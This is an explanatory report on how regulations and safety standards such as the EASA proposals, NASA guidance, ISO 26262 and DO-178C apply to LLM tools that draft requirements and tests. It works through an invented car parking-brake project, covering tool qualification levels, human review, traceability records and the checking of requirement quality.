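EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and EASA plans to extend the framework to generative AI later. It therefore contains no rules tailored to an aircraft supplier's use of an LLM to draft requirements.

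The proposal is also some way from becoming binding. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA lists holders of design organisation approvals, the companies it authorises to design aircraft and parts, among the stakeholders affected by the rulemaking.

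The agency's technical guidance is further along than its rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper and took comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3 and techniques including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. Because it is draft guidance, applicants can use it to prepare for a conversation with the agency but do not have to follow it.

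EASA's clearest statement on human oversight, in the September conference paper, is that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". EASA wants that person to have a clear and workable role, including training, responsibility, alerts and a way to override the system and recover from its errors. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. The brake team could ask the same question about the week before a deadline, when many drafts are waiting for review and the reviewer who knows the customer specification is away.

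The paper is also unusual in covering AI tools that engineers use in their own work. For AI-based tools used by approved organisations, EASA would let the need for tool qualification depend on risk and on whether someone fully and independently verifies the output. Tool qualification is documented evidence that a tool can be trusted for a given use, and existing safety standards such as ISO 26262 and DO-178C have their own rules for it. There is already interest in such tools. AVweb reports that one of the ten finalists in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September was an assistant for engineers working through certification requirements.

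### NASA's advice on safety-critical use

*Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a topic in NASA's software engineering handbook, already covers applications built on LLMs, systems that retrieve documents for a model, and agents that use tools. It addresses AI in NASA's "software systems and decision workflows", which is broad enough to include a requirements generator, though much of the advice suits software that runs during a mission better than a drafting aid.

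Until NASA's policy develops further, the handbook topic recommends that projects keep AI to applications that are not safety-critical, unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented AI safety case and risk controls. The handbook stresses that AI software must still meet all of the agency's mandatory software requirements, which are set out in NPR 7150.2.

In other passages, NASA allows AI as safety-critical code if the project has vetted its plan for development, training and testing and can explain why it is using AI there. NASA also warns that "no provable means yet exists to certify AI/ML for safety-critical roles" and calls for human oversight and independent verification. A project can follow both passages by treating AI in such a role as an exception that it has to justify, and by never relying on the model's output alone. How the advice applies to drafting is less clear.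 The brake is safety-critical, but the generator does not operate it, and NASA gives no test for deciding whether a design tool counts as safety-critical when the product does.

NASA's practical advice transfers more easily. Before deployment, NASA wants an evaluation plan with success criteria, benchmarks and acceptance thresholds that allow for probabilistic output. Projects should keep models, prompts, documents and evaluation results under version control, so that the brake team could trace a bad requirement to the prompt and model version that produced it. They should also keep evaluating the application in use and plan for changes the provider makes to the model.

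Projects should also base the level of human oversight on the AI's risk, speed and autonomy, and then measure whether the oversight works. NASA suggests recording how often people override the system and how long they spend on the task. Neither the AI Act nor EASA's September paper offers a measure this concrete, and a team can start collecting both figures with almost no extra work. If the brake reviewers accepted all 600 drafts unchanged, at 20 seconds each, the drafts might be excellent or the reviewers might have stopped reading. The team could find out by adding a few known errors to the next batch.

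### A stricter rule in drug manufacturing

Medicines regulators have proposed stricter limits on LLMs. The European Commission's July 2025 consultation draft of Annex 22 to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines says that companies should not use generative AI or LLMs in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In non-critical applications, qualified and trained staff must be responsible for ensuring that the outputs suit their intended use, which the draft describes as a human in the loop. Human approval can move an application into a lower risk class under the framework of Otten and colleagues, but under the draft annex no amount of human review would make an LLM acceptable in a critical application. A similar rule for car design might bar an LLM from drafting the brake's holding requirement while allowing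 it to draft the user manual, so a company would need to decide which artefacts are critical before deciding how to review them.

### The engineer who answers for the work

Engineers have the same professional duties whatever tools they use. In the United States, state laws reserve many engineering services for licensed professional engineers, who must be in responsible charge of the work they seal. The model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision. An engineer who only reads a finished draft has exercised some supervision, but it is debatable whether that amounts to control.

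The Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considered an engineer's use of AI in Case 24-02. In this hypothetical case, an environmental engineer used AI to draft a report and generate design plans for the same client. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but gave the plans only a high-level review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

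The Board found that the engineer had acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge of the plans, though it did not consider the use of AI drafting tools unethical in itself. It also objected to the engineer putting the client's private information into an open AI tool without permission. The same objection could apply to pasting a carmaker's confidential specification into a public chatbot. The Board's opinions are guidance, and state licensing boards make the binding decisions. But the case closely parallels the brake project because safety features were left out, as the battery requirement was.

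The American Society of Civil Engineers similarly states in Policy Statement 573 (2024) that AI cannot be held accountable and cannot replace an engineer's training, experience and professional judgement. The policy statement sets out the society's view but does not establish a procedure for reviewing an AI draft.

Surveyors have more detailed obligations. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has a professional standard on the responsible use of AI, in force since 9 March 2026, which binds its members and the firms it regulates. When an AI output has a material impact on their service, surveyors must assess its reliability and record that assessment in writing. They must also tell clients in writing, in advance, that they will use AI. This gives clients a chance to object or to ask how the surveyor will check the output. The NSPE's Board, by contrast, saw no general duty to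 disclose AI use unless the contract requires it. It treated AI more like any other design software, which is reasonable as long as the engineer checks the result.

The brake engineers may be unlicensed. Most US states don't require a licence for engineers who design products for a manufacturer, and car-parts suppliers in Europe commonly employ engineers without any comparable licence. For such a team, the duty to direct and answer for the work depends on the company's own process. The company could still apply the standard of responsible charge by naming an engineer for each group of requirements. Before the LLM runs, that engineer would decide which sources it may use and which failure conditions the drafts have to cover, including a flat battery. The engineer could then check the drafts against their own list and find any failure condition that has no requirement.

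## When a human check replaces tool qualification

Safety standards formally recognize a review in which an engineer compares generated drafts with an independent list of failure conditions. If a company can show that its engineers would very probably catch a software tool's mistakes, it does not have to show that the tool itself is trustworthy. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, has this rule in Part 8, under "confidence in the use of software tools". DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, has a similar rule that is stricter about partial checks.

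The rule is older than LLMs and also covers compilers and test benches. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) explains that a company can either verify a tool's output by hand or use a qualified tool. The company using the tool is responsible for qualifying it, even if the vendor supplies supporting documents, and the qualification holds only for a specific application. The brake team therefore could not buy a "qualified" LLM and use it for any task.

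### How ISO 26262 rates a tool

The company first evaluates each tool, then qualifies those that need it. *ISO 26262 – Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs* (Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues, 2012) describes this procedure for the 2011 edition of the standard. The 2018 edition kept the same levels.

Evaluation starts with tool impact (TI). A tool is TI1 if its errors cannot introduce a fault into the safety-related product or let one go unnoticed. Every other tool is TI2, including any whose impact is unclear. Software that formats meeting minutes would be TI1. The brake team's test generator is TI2 because a missing test could leave a brake fault undetected.

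For a TI2 tool, engineers next rate tool error detection (TD). They list the ways the tool could go wrong, even if they know of no actual bug, and look for something in the process that would catch or prevent each error. Slotosch and colleagues distinguish checks, which find an error after it happens, from restrictions, which prevent it, for instance by limiting the tool's inputs. TD1 means high confidence that the process will prevent or detect the errors, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers all remaining cases. Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support For ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*, a sponsored article from the chip-design industry, warns against reading TD3 as "low", since it is the level for a team that makes no stronger claim.

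The two ratings together give the tool confidence level (TCL).

| | TD1: high confidence in detection | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1: cannot affect safety** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2: could affect safety** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. For TCL2 and TCL3 tools, ISO 26262 offers four methods: a record of successful past use, an assessment of how the vendor developed the tool, validation of the tool by testing, and development of the tool to a safety standard. How strongly it recommends each method depends on the TCL and on the product's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, D being the most demanding.

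Semiconductor Engineering argues that TCL1 is the lowest level of confidence a process can require, although the name "confidence level" makes it sound like a mark of quality and some vendors advertise it as one. If a second engineer recalculates every result from a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet can be quite unreliable without endangering anyone, because the process relies on the second engineer instead.

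A tool can be safe in one use and risky in another. Slotosch and colleagues give the example of a compiler, which turns source code into a program the hardware can run. If the compiler corrupts the product's code, a test that compares the product's output with reference values will very likely expose the error. If it corrupts the test program instead, the test may pass a faulty product.

They applied the method to an automotive tool chain of 37 tools with 136 uses. Under the existing process, 11 tools were rated TCL2 or TCL3 and would have needed qualification. After the company added checks, most of which took no more effort than reading a log file, only one tool still needed qualification. The analysis took an average of two days per tool. Slotosch worked at Validas, which sells software for this kind of analysis, so the savings were reported by an interested party, but the method's logic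 doesn't depend on them.

A simple human check can replace tool qualification less often for an LLM than for a conventional tool such as a compiler. A reviewer can tell from a log file that somebody ran a compiler with the wrong settings, but not that a set of 400 LLM-generated tests lacks one for a flat battery.

### The brake test generator, classed twice

The generator derives 400 test cases from the 200 brake requirements. Suppose the team considers three errors the generator could make: a wrong expected result, a test that can never fail, and a missing test.

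*Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) shows how the never-failing test could arise. Péter Seres, who works for Astra Labs, a company that promotes its own AI assurance tool, gave this talk at ESA's *Software Product Assurance Conference 2025*. In his example, an engineer asks an LLM for a test of a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The generated test gets its "expected" temperature by calling the same function, so it compares the function with itself and passes however wrong the temperature is.

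The table gives the rating for each error under two invented reviews. Before seeing any generated tests, the engineer in the documented review lists the conditions that need testing. The engineer works from the customer specification and records the result for each test. In the cursory review, an engineer scrolls through the 400 tests, compares a few with the drafted requirements and approves the batch.

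| Possible error | Documented review | Cursory review |
|---|---|---|
| The test uses a 12% slope instead of 20% | The engineer compares the figure with the customer specification: TD1 | The drafted requirement also has 12%, so the figures agree: TD3 |
| The test can never fail | The engineer runs it on software with a deliberate fault and sees it pass: TD1 | The test looks normal and passes: TD3 |
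| There is no test for a flat battery | The engineer's list has an entry with no matching test: TD1 | Nothing on the screen points to the gap: TD3 |
| **Overall** | **TCL1, no qualification** | **TCL3, qualification needed** |

The software is identical in both columns, and so is its error rate. Only the review differs.

A later test that catches only some errors would not improve the cursory rating. The slope test that UN Regulation No. 13-H requires would expose a brake built for a 12% slope, but not one that releases when the battery dies. Slotosch and colleagues let the least detectable error set the level for the whole tool, so this one gap in detection is enough to keep the generator at TCL3.

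The better result takes more time. Reviewing 400 test cases at five minutes each takes about 33 hours, not counting the time to write the list of conditions or run tests on faulty software. The TCL1 argument also holds only while the team keeps doing the review. If the team skips the list in the week before a deadline, that week's tests come from an unqualified tool and have not been adequately checked.

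A medium-risk use still needs the application validation that Otten and colleagues require, even when the tool is classified as TCL1. The team needs to know how often the generator leaves out tests, partly because a reviewer who expects two gaps in 400 will search differently from one who expects 40.

### What an assessor would want to see

At TCL1, an assessor has much more reason to inspect the review than the LLM. Semiconductor Engineering notes that a TD1 claim needs strong arguments and evidence, such as redundant tools or laborious reviews of the results, and that it is often not feasible for a tool on its own. ISO 26262 sets no percentage for "high" confidence, so the company has to argue that its own detection is good enough.

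The argument should begin with the list of possible errors, because a review procedure that only checks whether each test is correct cannot detect missing tests. Slotosch and colleagues build a simple plausibility check into their software, based on the rule that one step can detect errors from another only if some artefact passes between them. By the same reasoning, the brake team's reviewer needs the customer specification as well as the drafted requirements.

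The assessor would then look for review records showing who reviewed each test, against which version of the specification, what they found and what they changed. A technical restriction, such as a test database that rejects any test without a completed review record, would strengthen the case because the review would not depend on the team's discipline in a busy week.

Records show that people reviewed the tests, but not that they would have noticed an error. To measure that, the team could delete 20 sound tests from a batch and count how many of the gaps the reviewer reports. A reviewer who finds all 20 could still, at 95% confidence, be missing up to 14% of such gaps in the long run. Finding 60 out of 60 would lower that limit to about 5%. The deleted tests should resemble the ones the LLM actually omits, since a missing test for the main holding function is much easier to spot than one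 for a rare combination of faults.

A second LLM could add another check, but Slotosch and colleagues point out that redundant tools sharing a component can fail in the same way at the same time. Two models trained on much the same text might both overlook the flat battery, so the assessor would want evidence that their mistakes differ.

### How aviation decides

DO-178C grades airborne software by the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) explains that level A is the most critical and has the strictest objectives, while level E has none. The committee that finished revising the standard in 2011 also produced a separate document on tools, DO-330. DO-178C determines when a company must qualify a tool, and DO-330 describes how.

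A tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C calls for and nobody verifies its output. Each process exists to produce evidence about the software, and that evidence depends on the tool's reliability unless a person inspects the output, in which case the inspection provides the evidence. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) sets the threshold at full manual verification, so a spot check would not remove the need for qualification.

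A tool that does need qualification gets one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), from TQL-1, the most rigorous, to TQL-5. The level depends on the software level and on three criteria. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools for avionics, describes these criteria as follows.

| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The output is part of the airborne software, and the tool could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
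| 2. The tool could fail to detect an error, and the company uses it to eliminate or reduce other processes | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3. The tool could fail to detect an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose the brake supplier also makes level A software for an aircraft's wheel brakes and uses the same test generator there. If engineers verify every generated test, the generator needs no qualification. If they don't, criterion 1 does not apply, because the tests are not part of the airborne software. The generator could let an error through, so it would probably fall under criterion 3, at TQL-5. If the company also used the generated tests to justify reducing its code reviews, criterion 2 would apply and the level would rise to TQL-4. An LLM that wrote the flight code, with nobody verifying it, would need TQL-1, which approaches the rigour required for level A software.

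A partial check reduces tool qualification requirements more under the automotive standard ISO 26262 than under the aviation standard DO-178C. ISO 26262 allows for errors to be detected anywhere in the process, and a fairly good check puts the tool in TCL2 instead of TCL3. Under DO-178C, whether the company must qualify the tool at all depends on whether the tool's output is verified. Slotosch and colleagues point out that the classification then doesn't account for other steps that might catch the tool's errors. EASA's proposal for AI-based tools would similarly make qualification depend partly on full and independent verification of the output.

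### Why an LLM is hard to qualify

If the brake team cannot defend its review, it has to qualify the generator, and all four methods in ISO 26262 run into difficulties.

Validation by testing looks the most practical. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes how engineers treated a verification tool as a black box and qualified it with a set of test problems. They tested only a subset of cases because that was enough to prove the tool accurate. This reasoning works for a tool that treats similar inputs alike and gives the same answer every time. An LLM's output varies between runs, so a pass is closer to a sample of its behavior than to a proof of its accuracy. A generator that gets one task in 100 wrong would pass a suite of 50 tasks about 60% of the time, and would then write about four bad tests for the brake.

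Two other methods, assessing the vendor's development process and relying on development to a safety standard, need records from inside the company that built the tool. Vendors of conventional tools often sell a qualification kit with requirements, known error messages and test reports. Providers of general-purpose LLMs do not normally develop them to a safety standard, and they publish only some details of their training. Even full access would not solve the problem. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the report on AI and functional safety that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, notes that the parameters a neural network learns from data are often too complex for people to understand, analyse and verify.

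DO-330 raises a related problem because it requires a document specifying what the tool should do. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches software for violations of stated properties, lists what the program's developers would need for qualification, including this document, a verification plan, a process for reporting and resolving anomalies, and control over which version engineers use. The developers of such a program can state which properties it checks and where its coverage ends. The brake generator's specification, however, would have to be something like "produces every test that the requirement needs". Nobody can check whether the generator meets that specification without first working out which tests the requirement needs, which is the job the team wanted to hand over.

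The remaining method, a record of successful use, is weakened by frequent new versions, because confidence in one model does not automatically carry over to its successor. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), DO-330 lets a company reuse a qualification without further work only if the tool version, operating requirements, environment, qualification level and supporting records all stay the same. If the tool has changed, an impact analysis determines which parts of the old qualification are still valid. A compiler's release notes may show that only one function changed, but a new LLM can differ in all of its billions of parameters, so the analysis can treat very little as unaffected.

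The team could reduce this last problem by downloading an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, and running the same copy until the brake goes into production. The team would then know which version wrote each test, though the output could still vary and the training would be no easier to inspect.

Seres considers DO-330 qualification "currently not feasible for LLMs". He recommends that companies treat the LLM as an unqualified tool, trace every artefact it generates and track whether somebody has reviewed it. Astra Labs has a commercial interest in this approach. Models have improved a great deal since September 2025, but better output does not give them a specification, development records or a stable version. "Not feasible" may still be too strong for narrow tasks. For example, an application that only rewrites requirements into a fixed sentence pattern has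 a checkable specification, and ISO 26262 does not prevent a company from validating it with a large enough test set. Others would qualify the whole workflow instead of the model.

### NVIDIA's requirements reviewer

A public example of the TCL1 route comes from NVIDIA. *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, slides dated 10 June 2026) describes an LLM application that reviews software requirements for DriveOS, NVIDIA's operating system for vehicles. It checks how engineers have broken requirements down into smaller ones, and whether the requirements are correct, complete and consistent.

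They are motivated by the volume of work. Thousands of artefacts produce tens of millions of pairs that might need comparing, and they estimate that doing this manually would take tens of thousands of engineering days.

The central design decision is that the application cannot edit anything. It reports findings on requirements, and a person decides what to do about them. Di Miscio and Saracino argue that this leaves overconfidence in the reviewer as the only danger, whereas a generator can add new errors to the work product. They would introduce generation only after the review process has been shown to work, with AI reviewers checking the generators and people overseeing both.

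They also split the processing into eight phases and looked for errors in each. Five phases are ordinary deterministic software, such as fetching requirements from a database and storing results. Two phases that prepare the data are hybrids. Only one, the analysis, consists mainly of LLM calls. This split confines the unpredictable behavior to known phases and lets the team handle the rest with conventional methods.

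Four risks remained. Malformed input could corrupt the requirements before the LLM reads them, and malformed output could turn a "fail" into a "pass" in the results database. In the LLM phase, the application could report a defect that isn't there (a false positive), which could lead an engineer to "correct" a sound requirement. It could also miss a real defect (a false negative), which might then stay hidden until late in the project.

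Di Miscio and Saracino tune the application for recall, the share of real defects it flags, because a missed defect is worse than an unnecessary alert. Suppose ten of the 200 brake requirements were defective and the application flagged 40, including all ten. Its recall would be 100%, but only a quarter of its alerts would be right. Di Miscio and Saracino accept some false alerts and try to limit them with several models that vote, better prompts and careful model selection. They also test the application on a reference set, which contains example tasks with agreed answers. They use several kinds of measure because common text-similarity scores can be misleading about details that matter for safety.

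The tool's impact is TI2, because it can influence safety-related requirements by introducing or masking errors. The claimed detection level is TD1, based on the tool's design, checks on its input and output, rules for how engineers use it, and later activities that would reveal a missed defect. The expected result is TCL1, provided that nobody uses the application's findings as the only evidence that the requirements are adequate.

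TCL1 is the team's own expectation, not an assessor's verdict, and the slides give no detection rates to support TD1. The claim is most convincing if engineers review the requirements as thoroughly as they would without the tool, because a defect the tool misses then leaves them no worse off. But people who receive a clean report may look less carefully, and the slides list automation bias and complacency among the risks. Measuring how many defects engineers find with and without the tool would make the case for TD1 much stronger. Even so, Di Miscio and Saracino's analysis is more careful than the low rating Otten and colleagues give their own requirements checker, because it treats the missed defect as a separate risk.

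The brake team cannot assume that NVIDIA's result applies to its test generator. Engineers who know the product have still written and reviewed any bad requirement that NVIDIA's application fails to flag. But if the brake generator leaves out a test, the output review may be the first time anyone has thought about that part of the brake. The team could instead follow NVIDIA's order, with engineers writing the tests and an LLM looking for gaps. It could then switch to generated tests once it knows how many gaps its reviewers catch.

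### Standards for AI-based tools

ISO 26262 and DO-178C predate LLMs, and their tool rules do not specifically address tools that learned their behaviour from data. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, partly fills this gap. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI systems that engineers use to design and develop safety functions, such as the brake generator.

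The report's classification, which has usage levels B1 and B2 for development tools, lets different elements of an application fall into different technology classes. The program libraries that run a neural network can be Class I even when the trained model is not. The brake team could therefore develop its document search, database and approval gate as ordinary software, much as NVIDIA did with its deterministic phases, and concentrate its extra effort on the model. The classification is less helpful for a Class II model. The report calls for an "appropriate set of requirements", which the company has to assemble from existing risk-reduction concepts and a long review of techniques. The report also assumes that a tool at level B1 or B2 does not keep learning while engineers use it.

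TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives companies information but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements in Part 1, give guidance in Part 2 and provide examples in Part 3. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a page on Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, the requirements also cover AI-based development tools, and companies should apply them together with existing functional safety standards. In June 2026, ISO listed all three parts as committee drafts whose comment period had closed, so the text can still change before publication.

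The draft also has an annex directly relevant to the brake generator. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project that promotes Linux in safety-critical systems, lists it as Appendix C, on the classification and qualification of AI tools. The slides don't describe its content, so it is unclear whether a human check will count for as much there as it does in ISO 26262. They also mention an aviation standard on AI, ED-324/ARP6983, planned for publication at the end of 2026. A car supplier that wants to use an LLM before TS 22440 is published has to make its case under Part 8 of ISO 26262, as NVIDIA's engineers did.

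## Generating requirements: errors and checks

Human review can replace tool qualification only if reviewers know which errors to look for. When an LLM drafts requirements, an error can arise at any step between the customer specification and the approved baseline. A wrong slope figure looks the same in the draft whether it came from an outdated file, a failed search or the model itself, so the team needs a record of each step to find the cause.

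### From source document to baseline

The brake team's application searches the customer specification, builds a prompt from the passages it finds and sends the prompt to the model, which drafts requirements. Software then checks the drafts, an engineer decides on each one, and the approved requirements enter the baseline.

| Step | What can go wrong | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | The file is out of date, or conversion to text drops a table | File name, version and supplier |
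| Retrieval | The search misses a relevant passage | The passages that went into the prompt |
| Prompt | The instructions are vague, or two passages disagree | Template version, full prompt and time |
| Draft | The model invents, changes or omits something | Unedited output, model version and settings |
| Automatic checks | A rule passes a bad draft or raises too many false alarms | Rule version and the result for each draft |
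| Engineer's decision | The engineer approves a draft without opening the source | Name, date, decision, reason and any edits |
| Baseline | The wrong version enters, or tests still use an earlier draft | Approved text, with links to its source and tests |

In *Prompt engineering for facilitating requirement elicitation from multi-format inputs*, Razinskas proposes a data model for several of these records. It links each generated requirement to its input file, the prompt template, the exact prompt with a timestamp, and a quality assessment that includes the status of human review. The brake team would also need to save the model version and the retrieved passages, which the data model doesn't list.

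Even an accurate source document can mislead a model. *LLM-Assisted Requirements Engineering in Agile MDD*, by Spijkman, Molenkamp and colleagues, describes a case study of warehouse software in which ChatGPT-4o drafted a requirement for printing task sheets. Two members of the project team firmly rejected it, possibly because the existing process ran on paper and the new application would show the same information on screen. A customer specification that describes last year's brake could mislead a model in the same way.

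Retrieval errors are harder to spot because the draft gives no sign of them. A search for "parking brake" might miss the passage about "securing the stationary vehicle" that contains the 20% slope. The model then has no figure to copy and may write a plausible one, such as 12%.

Even with the right passages, a model can perform poorly if the prompt is badly organized. *Context Operations to Architecture Modelling Output from Large Language Models* (Marini and Krus, 2026) collects research on how models use long prompts. Models tend to overlook material in the middle and material far from the question. They also do worse when passages conflict, when the answer requires combining several passages, or when the passages are in an illogical order. The remedies are to put rules at the start and the most relevant passages near the question, and to repeat important material at the start and end of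 the prompt. Marini and Krus found no research on how these factors affect systems engineering tasks, so the brake team would have to test the remedies on its own documents.

Giving the model smaller tasks also helps. Spijkman and colleagues first got a few rather abstract requirements, then got more complete and specific ones by asking about one section of the design document at a time. But for the brake team, a model working on the section about releasing the brake doesn't have the drafts from the section about applying it, so somebody has to compare the two sets for conflicts.

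The team should keep the model's unedited output after an engineer corrects it. Otherwise nobody can later count how often the model was wrong or tell whether a new version makes different mistakes.

At the decision step, the engineer can accept a draft, correct it, reject it or ask the carmaker a question. Razinskas treats every generated requirement as a proposal that still has to go through the normal stakeholder review. A participant in the warehouse study gave a commercial reason for checking, warning that developers should not receive generated criteria until the analyst and the customer had checked them against their agreement, including the price.

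Once a requirement is in the baseline, LLMs can suggest its trace links, and newer models do this fairly well. In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 to find developer messages related to nine goals of the Rust programming language project. 91% of GPT-5.5's top five suggestions were valid when the search started from a specific work item and the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The figure was 73% when the search started from a broad project goal. The researchers had no complete list of the correct links among some 80,000 messages, so they could not measure how many the models missed.

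### What makes a single requirement good

The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) lists nine characteristics of a good requirement in its guide to writing requirements. Rule-based software can check some of them from the wording alone.

| Criterion | Meaning | What software can check | What an engineer must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Without it, a need would go unmet | Whether the draft cites a source | Whether the source really calls for it |
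| Appropriate | Its detail suits the level of the system it describes | Names of parts or technologies | Whether there is a good reason to prescribe a solution |
| Unambiguous | Readers can interpret it in only one way | Vague words such as "quickly" | Whether a technical term has two meanings |
| Complete | Readers can understand it without further information | Missing units, "to be confirmed" | Whether it includes every condition that matters |
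| Singular | It states one thing | A second "shall", the word "and" | Whether "and" joins two demands or two conditions |
| Feasible | The team can achieve it within its technical, cost and time limits | Values outside a preset range | Whether calculations and trials support it |
| Verifiable | Someone can prove that the product meets it | Whether it has a measurable value | Whether the test is practical |
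| Correct | It accurately expresses the need behind it | Whether its figures match the cited passage | Whether the passage is the right one and the reading is sound |
| Conforming | It follows the agreed template and style | Almost everything | Whether to allow an exception |

Software is best at checking a requirement's form. It can check every draft against a template or for forbidden words in seconds, so engineers shouldn't have to. Whether a requirement is necessary, correct and feasible depends on facts outside its text. A second LLM could try to judge these qualities, but Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026), in *Two Truths and A Lie?*, found that off-the-shelf models almost always missed faults of necessity and correctness.

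Software can also apply a simple rule that checks more than form, flagging every number in a draft that appears nowhere in the retrieved passages. This would catch the 12% slope and the invented release time of 0.8 seconds, but it would also raise some false alarms when the model has converted units. It would not catch a number copied from the wrong passage.

### A faulty requirement, corrected

Take an invented need: a fully loaded car parked on a hill must not roll away. The customer specification asks for a 20% slope, with the car facing uphill or downhill, at temperatures from −30 °C to 50 °C. The model drafts this requirement:

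"The electric parking brake shall quickly and reliably hold the vehicle on slopes of up to 12% in all weather conditions by means of a planetary gearbox, and shall notify the driver through the smartphone app."

It reads like the work of a professional, yet it fails all nine criteria.

| Criterion | Fault | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | The customer never asked for a smartphone message | Delete the message |
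| Appropriate | "Planetary gearbox" fixes the design before anyone has compared the options | Delete the gearbox |
| Singular | Holding the car and notifying the driver are separate demands | Deleting the message solves this too |
| Correct | The customer specified 20% | Change 12% to 20% |
| Complete | The load and the direction of the car are missing | Add "fully loaded" and "facing uphill or downhill" |
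| Unambiguous | "Quickly", "reliably" and "all weather conditions" have no fixed meaning | Give the temperature range, delete "reliably" and cover speed in a separate requirement |
| Verifiable | "Hold" sets no limit on movement or time | Ask the carmaker for both limits |
| Feasible | Nobody has checked whether the brake can produce the force | Calculate the force before approval |
| Conforming | The house template starts with a condition | Start with "When the driver has applied the parking brake" |

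If the carmaker answers that the car may move 10 mm in 30 minutes, the corrected requirement is: "When the driver has applied the parking brake, the brake shall limit the movement of the fully loaded vehicle to 10 mm in 30 minutes on slopes of up to 20%, facing uphill or downhill, at −30 °C to 50 °C."

The most dangerous fault was the slope, which the draft gave as 12% instead of 20%. The force pulling a parked car downhill is *mg* sin *θ*, where *m* is the car's mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and tan *θ* is the slope. For a loaded car of 2,000 kg, this is about 3,850 newtons on a 20% slope and 2,340 newtons on a 12% slope. A brake that only just met the draft requirement would provide about 61% of the force needed to hold the car on a 20% slope.

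The slope was also one of the hardest faults to notice. Any style checker would flag "quickly" and "reliably", but if the model had written "The brake shall hold the fully loaded vehicle on a 12% slope", the sentence would have passed every wording rule.

The limits on movement and time show what an engineer adds beyond proofreading. The customer specification didn't contain them, so checking against it would not have produced them. The time limit is needed because hot brake parts contract as they cool, and the clamping force can fall. An LLM asked to supply a missing limit would probably give a reasonable-looking number, but the team would have no grounds for trusting it.

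### Why omissions are harder to see

A reviewer who doubts the 12% figure can look it up, but a missing requirement gives the reviewer nothing to doubt.

The reviewer can find some omissions by starting from the customer specification instead of the drafts and checking which requirement covers each passage. Software can help by listing the passages that no draft cites. However, the list leaves out any passage that a draft cites but only partly covers, such as when the draft keeps "facing uphill" and drops "facing downhill".

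Links between the specification and the requirements also can't reveal needs that nobody wrote down. The carmaker may never have mentioned a flat battery because everyone in the industry knows that the brake has to stay on when the battery is flat. The set of links could then be complete even though both the specification and the draft requirements omit this need. To find this gap, an engineer needs another source, such as a hazard analysis, the requirements from an earlier brake, or a list of failure conditions written before reading the drafts.

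For this reason INCOSE has separate criteria for a whole set of requirements, including completeness and consistency. Norheim and colleagues describe methods that use an LLM to search a whole document for requirements with similar meanings, which may duplicate or contradict each other. Such methods could alert the engineer to two different release times. Because they compare existing text, they are better suited to finding conflicts than gaps.

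Researchers usually measure omissions against a reference set. Razinskas compared ChatGPT's output with hand-made reference lists for two projects, one with 34 requirements and one with 70. The best result, from a prompt containing several examples, covered 94% of the list in one project. At that rate, a set that should contain 200 requirements would lack 12. The brake team could not use this method to identify the missing requirements, because a new project has no reference list.

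### Expert style and invented figures

The main experiments on generating requirements used models that their developers have since replaced, so the percentages they report are a poor guide to how often a current model would go wrong. The kinds of error they describe are still worth checking for, since most arise when a model has to write something its sources don't settle.

Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Trust at Your Own Peril*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude on a fictional unmanned ground vehicle that finds and neutralises threats such as landmines. Specialists at the US Defense Acquisition University had written teaching documents about the vehicle. The researchers divided these into 52 short pieces and asked each model to write an equivalent of every piece, using three versions of the prompts. They compared the models' text with the specialists' using MAUVE, a statistical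 measure of similarity that runs from 0 to 1.

With the first two versions, every model scored close to 0. With the third, GPT-4 scored 0.91, GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.97 and Claude 0.99. The third version mainly added a limit on the length of each answer, such as four sentences. A length limit can hardly have improved the engineering that much, so the score reflects style much more than quality.

The researchers next read Claude's answers from the third version, the set with the highest score, and found three recurring faults.

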